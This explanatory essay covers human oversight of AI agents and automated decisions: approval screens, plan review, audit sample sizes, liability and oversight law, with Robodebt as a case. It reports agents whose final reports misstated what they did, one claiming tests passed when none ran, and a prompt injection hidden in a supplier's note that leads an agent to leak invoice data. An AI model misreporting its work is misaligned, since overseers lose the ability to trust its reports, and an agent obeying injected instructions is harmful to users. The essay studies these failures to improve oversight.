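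Still, reviewing only irreversible actions could save reviewers a lot of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company in the earlier example, whose AI makes 20,000 decisions a day, would have 160 to check. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 13 hours and require three reviewers instead of 278. But Claude rated the actions and judged each one in isolation, so the figure may not reflect harm that builds up over several steps.

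### Plans and single actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such harm. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

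The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 |
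| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts could be due to chance. Better screens also took about twice as long to read and led people to refuse more safe requests. If the same rates held where only one request in 100 was unsafe, people using the best screen instead of the simplest would refuse about 19 more safe requests for every extra unsafe one they stopped. That tradeoff is worthwhile before an irreversible payment, but not for routine file edits.

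Reviewing a plan lets a person judge the whole course of action before anything happens. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature in which the agent sets out what it intends to do and the user can edit or approve the plan. A reviewer with ten minutes for a 50-step task could spend all of it on the plan or 12 seconds on each step. A reviewer who approves each step of moving a database may also never ask whether the company should move it at all. People reject plans far more often than single requests, as Anthropic's usage figures showed.

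Many developers already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company. They put effort into drafting plans with the agent and splitting work into small pieces, and rarely watched the agent run. But Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users intervene more. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users, although they also let it run without any manual approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent. The data can't show whether those interruptions caught errors.

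*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent based on an older model for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Their involvement helped to repair flawed plans, but plausible plans also led them to trust the agent when it was wrong, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

The agent may not follow the plan either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 2,646 real coding sessions in which the agent had stated a plan. On average, agents dropped 27.7 percent of the planned steps. This is not necessarily a fault, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed further from its plan. But the user may not find out, because agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed, the more its report resembled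 the original plan. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although the log recorded no test runs.

Plan review therefore works best with a second check before any irreversible step, based on the log rather than the agent's own account. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that many companies handle approvals in a separate system, so the software running the agent cannot ensure that every route to an irreversible action requires approval. It proposes building the approval into the workflow as a barrier. Its experiments show that this is feasible but do not compare it with approval systems already in use.

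### How many cases should an audit check?

Choosing cases by risk leaves an institution ignorant about the outputs it judged safe. A random audit covers those too. If a share $e$ of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch a share $c$ of errors, each randomly chosen case has a chance $e \cdot c$ of revealing one. The chance that $n$ cases reveal none is $(1-ec)^n$. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing one or more errors, the audit needs

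$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-ec)}$$

When 1 percent of outputs are wrong, that means 299 cases if reviewers catch every error and 598 if they catch half. The table's last column again uses a catch rate close to that of Anthropic's testers.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases needed if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch 50% | If they catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | 2,139 |
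| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 21,397 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 | 213,980 |

Small audits are therefore almost useless for finding rare, severe errors, and a clean audit doesn't prove much. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that if a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$. An office that checks 300 rulings perfectly and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. If its reviewers catch only half of errors, that limit doubles to 2 percent.

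Auditors can find errors with far fewer checks if they know which cases to examine. Suppose claimants who left work because of illness make up 2 percent of all cases, and a model wrongly refuses half of them, so these errors affect 1 percent of all cases. Auditors sampling at random from all cases would have to check 299 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error, assuming they recognise every error they see. If they sampled only illness cases, they would have to check five. Complaints, appeals and past errors can suggest which groups to examine, but the office still needs some random checks across all cases to find problems that nobody suspects.

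Model updates make the task harder. An office that audits 100 rulings a month needs three months to reach 299. If the supplier changes the model every month, that sample mixes three versions. The 100 cases from the current version, even if all are clean, are consistent with an error rate of up to 3 percent. Results from earlier versions are still useful if little has changed, but the office can't assume that.

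### What auditing, monitoring and steering missed

These calculations assume that a reviewer can recognise an error by examining the case. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows how difficult this can be when an agent reaches a plausible answer by a faulty method. The report, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine research tasks properly.

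In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another group of flies, the same shortcut might have produced a wrong result.

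Auditing the whole process takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The lead researcher used a simple graph as a quick check on a task that classified flies' leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the graph should too. But the graph could look right even if every label was off by one video frame. That error can occur when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The team did not watch agents continuously, so the example is more about the limits of a good warning sign than the limits of live supervision.

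Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell it. With a brief prompt, the agent had to guess at the method, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. A detailed prompt risked giving away the solution, which would make success weak evidence of how the agent would perform for scientists who wrote less. Detailed prompts also cost more to run, and writing out every step takes much of the expert time that delegation was supposed to save.

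A few episodes from one laboratory can't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that auditors should sometimes examine the method even when the answer looks right, particularly if the office will use that method again.

### Which review designs work?

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers attentive, mostly from earlier research on automation, but did not test them. The evidence for the main designs varies widely.

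Planted errors are known mistakes that managers add to the review queue to see whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used one planted error and showed that the method can measure a catch rate. The method is also efficient. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 to encounter 50 real errors, but a manager can plant 50 at once. If reviewers catch 25 of them, their true catch rate is probably between about 36 and 64 percent. That estimate matters for planning. In calculations for *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases that agents had to pass to people by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent.

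It is less clear that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. They may learn to spot the planted errors, which could be easier to find than real ones. The office must also make sure that no planted error takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff rather than to improve the system.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's has been tested directly, but it did not improve performance in the heartbeat experiment. It may still be worth doing on a sample of cases, because the recorded answers show how well reviewers do unaided and how often they abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

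The evidence for giving reviewers breaks or rotating them is indirect. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a rest might help, but the experiment did not test breaks. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

When more cases arrive than reviewers can check carefully, an office has to delay some, narrow what it reviews or accept hurried checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how long people spend on each case. Curl's pause in accepting reports gave its maintainers relief, but there was no comparison group, so the pause can't establish whether limits lead to better decisions.

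Staged release comes from software companies, which often give an update to a few users first. Suppose a new model gets 5 percent of cases wrong. If an office uses it for 20,000 decisions at once, the model makes about 1,000 mistakes. If the office starts with 200 decisions and checks them all, the model makes about ten, and reviewers who catch half of errors have a more than 99 percent chance of noticing at least one. The calculation holds for common errors that show up quickly, but a small first stage will probably miss a fault that affects one case in 10,000, or one whose effects appear a year later.

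Technical tests support making actions reversible, but there is not yet evidence that it reduces harm in real use. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of 2,158 agent runs to see which actions their rules would have referred to a person. One rule became stricter about sending data out once an agent had read some data. It flagged all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that referred any change to a person, and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. The stricter rule caught the 11 extra cases only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way of leaking data, and the replay could not show whether people would have refused the actions.

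### Making the deployer pay

An institution will use these designs only if it has a reason to pay for them. In the earlier example, a 30-dollar check would prevent an expected 50 dollars of damage, but the firm skipped it because it bore only 20 dollars of that damage itself. If the law made the firm compensate everyone it harmed, its expected loss would rise to 50 dollars and it would save money by checking.

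Insurance can turn that future loss into a present cost. An insurer covering the damage would have to charge an average of at least 50 dollars for each unchecked output. If it charged almost nothing for checked outputs, the firm would save money by spending 30 dollars on each check. The insurer could base its prices on evidence from planted errors and random audits. But if the premium is the same whether or not the firm checks, insurance weakens the incentive to check, because the insurer pays for the mistakes.

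Liability also depends on whether people can trace the harm. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a model may never be able to show that a better model would have offered an interview. When several companies supply parts of an agent, each can blame another. If only 40 percent of the damage leads to compensation, the firm's expected loss falls back to 20 dollars and it stops checking. Courts could in principle restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 2.5, but they would need to know how much harm goes uncompensated.

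Firms also have too little reason to prevent losses larger than they can pay. Suppose a firm with assets of 10 million dollars has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 million dollars a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 10,000 dollars. It would refuse to spend 100,000 dollars on a safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance for the full billion could correct this if an insurer would sell it, but insurers have little experience from which to price such disasters, and a fault in one widely used model could bring claims from many customers at once.

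Firms can also respond to liability by shifting blame. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "liability sponges", held responsible for failures they had no real power to prevent. If the reviewer who approved an output takes the blame, the firm has less reason to give reviewers time to review properly. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure access to the relevant records in advance, define what counts as an incident, and decide who has authority to stop an agent. Without such duties, a firm may prefer not to look for faults, since an audit creates evidence that it knew about them.

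Some errors never lead to a liability claim because nobody reports them. A person wrongly refused unemployment benefit may assume that the decision is correct and not appeal. The agency then pays nothing for its mistake and saves the cost of the benefit. Random audits of unappealed refusals could find such cases, but liability gives the agency no reason to carry them out.

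## What do laws on human oversight require?

Where liability gives an institution too little reason to check its decisions, a legislature can require it to involve a person. Some laws restrict decisions made without human involvement, and others set conditions for the people who oversee the system. None of the main laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time they must spend on each case, so the laws' effect depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret words such as "solely", "effectively" and "meaningful".

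### Europe's restriction on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

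The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a lender could have a clerk approve each automatic refusal and then say that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the EU closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data behind her score. It described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

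The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank would lend. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

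Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score that banks often disregarded might not count as a decision. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same institution runs the software and signs the result. If a European benefits office used Nevada's tool and its officials signed nearly every draft, a claimant could argue that the draft had played the determining role. The office could answer that its officials, unlike a bank looking at a SCHUFA score, had the whole file and were free to disagree.

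Breaking the rule can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an 825 million euro fine against Uber to Article 22.

The article may also change. The European Commission proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

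### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act goes further by describing what an overseer must be able to do. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems and fall partly on the provider, which develops the system, and partly on the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must supply a system that allows the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
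- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, in the European Commission's text, deployers must then choose people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. A referee who needed a supervisor's permission to reject a draft would arguably lack authority. Support could include enough time to read the file, but Article 26 does not mention time or limit caseloads. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

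The duty concerning automation bias is weak because knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice misled even doctors with AI training. However, Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". If tests showed that reviewers missed most errors, a regulator could argue that the system failed this requirement.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, both will confirm 4 percent when their errors are independent, but 8.8 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The rule therefore works best if the second person doesn't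 know what the first one decided.

But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, which suggests that police need the check. Article 26 forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on matches from recorded footage, but "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in the GDPR.

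None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Date | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems listed in Annex III by their use, such as recruitment, education, access to public benefits, policing and the courts |
| 2 August 2028 | AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery |

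The earlier date therefore applies to software that ranks job applicants, and the later date to AI in a hospital scanner. Many systems already in use by then will be covered only if they change afterwards, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces these transitional rules.

The duties may not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends on a system's intended use. An agent sold for general office work could cause serious harm without being on either high-risk list.

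### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions entirely to software if they tell the people affected and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy.

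The British Act is clearer than Article 22 that token approval is not enough. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. But ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The test is also much weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the restriction as long as somebody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody uses it.

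The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train its operators, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. An agency could argue that "principal basis" excludes a tool that only summarises evidence, like the one at Veterans Affairs, even though a summary that omits a key medical finding may decide the claim.

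Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are strengthening their controls on government AI through measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in some circumstances but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. Spatola is concerned that such laws focus on whether a person can intervene, while time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for that person to accept whatever the system recommends.

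### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies share two flaws.

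The first is that they assume reviewers can judge an algorithm's advice well, which most people can't. Reviewers often accept bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers, but they can make them trust wrong recommendations more.

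The second flaw follows from this. If a law treats a reviewer as a safeguard, an agency can use the reviewer to justify a system that would be unacceptable without one. In Green's main example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score but relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

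Human oversight can also shift blame from those who chose or supplied a system to those who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

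Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would also need experimental evidence that they can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve as a result. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would monitor how staff used the system. Under this proposal, Nevada would have had to give referees drafts containing known errors and count how many they caught.

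Green proposes letting an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because too much human intervention could make the results worse.

Green wrote before large language models were in wide use, and most of his evidence concerns risk scores. Later experiments, including Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, largely support his first point. But reviewers do not always fail. In one study Green cites, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Such differences are a good reason to test reviewers in each setting, as he proposes.

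A more serious difficulty is that a small county may be unable to afford that testing before buying software, while its existing procedure doesn't have to pass any test. If the software would have reduced errors, residents lose that benefit while the county gathers evidence or gives up. A state could reduce the problem by testing a common system once for all its counties, though each county would still need to check that its own reviewers had enough time.

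### Is a named reviewer still worth having?

Human review can be worth requiring even if reviewers catch few errors. A named official can be made to give reasons, and a claimant who believes the ruling is wrong can ask that official to reopen the file. Without one, the agency and its supplier may blame each other when the claimant complains. The official also has a professional reputation to protect. On this view, catching errors is only one purpose of review, and a catch rate of 14 percent is little guide to how well review serves the others.

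This is a good argument for naming someone, but not for treating that person's approval as evidence that the decision is right. The argument is weaker if the official never had time to consider the case, because any reasons they give afterwards will be reasons for accepting the draft. In Detroit, naming the investigators made it easier for their superiors to avoid responsibility. An agency could avoid this by naming both the person who decides the case and a senior manager who answers for the choice of system and each reviewer's caseload. The AI Act partly does this by placing the Article 26 duties on the organisation instead of the individual overseer.

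The official who hears complaints doesn't have to be the one who approved the decision. An agency could let software make routine decisions and have a few officials spend an hour on each disputed case. Someone would still be responsible, and people could still appeal, without officials having to hurriedly sign every file. However, this would not help people who never complain.

### Thirty-two seconds

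The company in the earlier example had 30 reviewers for 20,000 AI decisions a day, which left about 32 seconds for each. Suppose that it is a British lender and claims that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. The closest thing to a detailed test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that sets out what a reviewer should do in every case. A regulator could look for evidence on each point:

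| What the draft guidance expects | Evidence against the lender |
|---|---|
| Review while the outcome can still change | Logs showing that refusals took effect before anyone approved them |
| Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Targets that penalise reviewers for overriding the AI |
| Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Reviewers who do not know about its common faults |
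| Consideration of the relevant information | Approvals from people who never opened the file, or had no time to read it |

The lender might satisfy the first three and fail the last. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 128 words in 32 seconds, but a 3,000-word loan file takes twelve and a half minutes. Simpler decisions may need less than 32 seconds. The ICO gives the example of a manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, which might involve checking only a few arrival times. The regulator would have to compare the time available with the material that the decision required. An average can also mislead, since some reviewers may spend ten minutes on difficult files and two seconds on the rest.

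A high approval rate is weaker evidence. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are really automated. But if the lender's reviewers alter 56 decisions a day and never change a correct one, they could be catching every error of an AI that is wrong 0.28 percent of the time, or only 14 percent of the errors of one that is wrong 2 percent of the time. The regulator can't tell which without knowing the AI's true error rate.

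Planted errors would help show how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers working at their normal speed caught seven out of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between about 7 and 26 percent. No British rule defines such a rate as too low, and the lender could reply that the errors were hard to spot. The regulator could test that claim by giving the same reviewers a similar set of 50 planted errors and five minutes for each case. If they then caught 30, the lender's time limit would be the likely reason for most of the errors they missed the first time.

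The regulator would not have to assemble all of this alone, because data protection law makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its main principles. The draft guidance also tells them to record how a person was involved in each decision. A lender with no such records would find it hard to defend its claim. The standard is still unsettled. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

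The draft guidance also gives the lender an incentive to hurry through every case instead of reviewing some carefully. With the same staff, the lender could review 2,160 cases a day for five minutes each and leave the other 89 percent to the AI. If careful review caught 60 percent of errors and hurried review caught 5 percent, this would find about 6.5 percent of all errors, slightly more than hurrying through every case. It could find many more if the lender chose the riskiest files. But the guidance says spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

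British law allows the lender to choose the better design, provided the decisions do not use sensitive data. The lender would have to accept that the unchecked decisions are automated and give applicants the required safeguards. In the EU it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. A lender that claims meaningful review of every case avoids these obligations unless a regulator investigates, so it has an incentive to keep the 32-second reviewers.

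## How can a person challenge an automated decision?

To challenge a loan refusal made after a 32-second review, an applicant must first learn that software was involved, then find out why it recommended refusal, and then reach someone who can change the result. How much the law helps depends partly on who made the decision. A private lender in the United States has to do only what particular statutes require. A government agency that takes away something protected, such as a benefit a person already receives, must also provide due process, a fair procedure that includes notice and a hearing.

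### How much process is due?

American courts decide how much procedure is enough with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge wrote back to disagree, but the agency ended his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

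- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before an agency ended welfare payments. In Eldridge's case, it thought he had less to lose than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and he would get back pay if he won. It also thought mistakes were less likely, since the decision rested mainly on doctors' written reports and claimants could answer the agency's reasons before losing any money. Holding a hearing in every case and paying ineligible people while they waited would also be expensive.

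The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. According to the opinion on FindLaw, their reversal rates ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted. For example, if 560 of 10,000 people appealed and 330 won, the reversal rate would be 59 percent of appeals but 3.3 percent of all decisions. Using the lower figure as an error rate assumes that every decision nobody appealed was correct.

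Suppose an AI system now decides when disability benefits should stop, and it ends them for 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly. The private interest at stake is much the same as it was in *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976. Someone who receives $1,500 a month and waits eight months for a hearing goes without $12,000. Back pay can replace that money later, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened during the wait.

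The risk of error may be greater when an AI makes the ruling. The court trusted reports by doctors who had examined the claimant, whereas an AI ruling depends on how a model reads those reports. Automated letters at Veterans Affairs, for example, left out findings in the veteran's favour.

The government's burden depends on the safeguard. Suppose hearings before each stoppage cost $1,000 each, prevent 450 of the 500 mistakes and keep payments going for three more months. The hearings would cost $10 million, and the extra benefits for the 9,500 ineligible people would cost about $43 million. Suppose instead that an official spends an hour reviewing each file and the claimant's reply, at $100 a case, and catches 300 of the mistakes. That would cost $1 million. A court applying *Mathews* would probably refuse to order the hearings but might well order the file review, especially if the AI had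 saved the agency more than an hour of work per case.

The test gives less protection to people with unusual cases because the court judged procedures by how they work in most cases. An AI system that is right 98 percent of the time could pass even if it wrongly stopped benefits for half of the people with one rare disease.

Federal policy on AI tells agencies to offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal where possible, according to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, a survey of American law. But the policy does not appear to require agencies to tell people that AI was used in their case, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

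### Secret scores

A right to respond to a decision is of little use to someone who can't check the basis for it. The Houston school district rated its teachers by comparing pupils' test results with statistical predictions, and used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. A private company calculated the ratings and kept its method secret. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, claiming that teachers had no way to verify ratings that could lead to their dismissal.

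In 2017 a federal judge held that this due process claim was strong enough to go to trial. Mistakes in the data or the code could go unnoticed, and the district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change their colleagues' scores. But the judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims and did not order the company to reveal its method. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, so no court finally decided whether the district had broken the law.

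Eric Loomis made a similar argument against the COMPAS sentencing score in 2016 and lost. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman explain that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS's developer to keep its method secret and held that due process was satisfied because Loomis could check the personal information that went into the score. That check is weak because a faulty formula can turn accurate information into a wrong score. The court also held that a score may not determine the sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its weaknesses. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

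The two cases differ partly because Houston could dismiss a teacher largely because of a score, while the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence. A 2016 federal ruling under Arkansas law also applied stricter requirements to systems that effectively make the decision. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that the ruling required agencies to understand such a system and explain its decisions. An agency that wants to keep its software secret therefore has a reason to describe it as one consideration among many, even if officials nearly always follow it.

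### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency gave people even less chance to respond. Between 2013 and 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with employers' records and accuse people of fraud. The system sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had truthfully reported a week without pay appeared to have lied. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used and treated silence as evidence of guilt. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit. The state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found that 93 percent were wrong.

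In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had seized their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a hearing. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their right to due process under the state constitution. The ruling came nearly seven years after the lawsuit began and established only that such a claim was possible. The state later settled for $20 million.

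A Dutch court case stopped SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them, so few could have appealed. Civil rights groups and a trade union instead challenged the law behind the system, arguing that it violated the right to private life, so nobody had to prove that the system's judgement of them was wrong.

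In 2020 the District Court of The Hague agreed and held that the law had no binding effect. The state had not disclosed how the system assessed risk, so the court could not verify how it worked or whether it discriminated. But the ruling did not forbid the government from combining data under a law with better safeguards, and it did not compensate the people SyRI had flagged.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made mistakes on a much larger scale than MiDAS. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used a simple arithmetical rule, with no machine learning, to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits.

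Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight (two weeks), but the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system dealt with this:

1. It divided a person's annual pay evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
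3. If the average was higher, it asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
4. If the person failed to do so, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. The system divides her A$26,000 in earnings by 26 and records A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. That produces an apparent overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With a 10 percent penalty, the demand comes to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

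Averaging would have been accurate for people who earned the same amount every fortnight. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford found in government data that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable incomes, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, an official examined the file and could require an employer to supply pay records before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier that they had no reason to keep. This is from the report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already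 provided.

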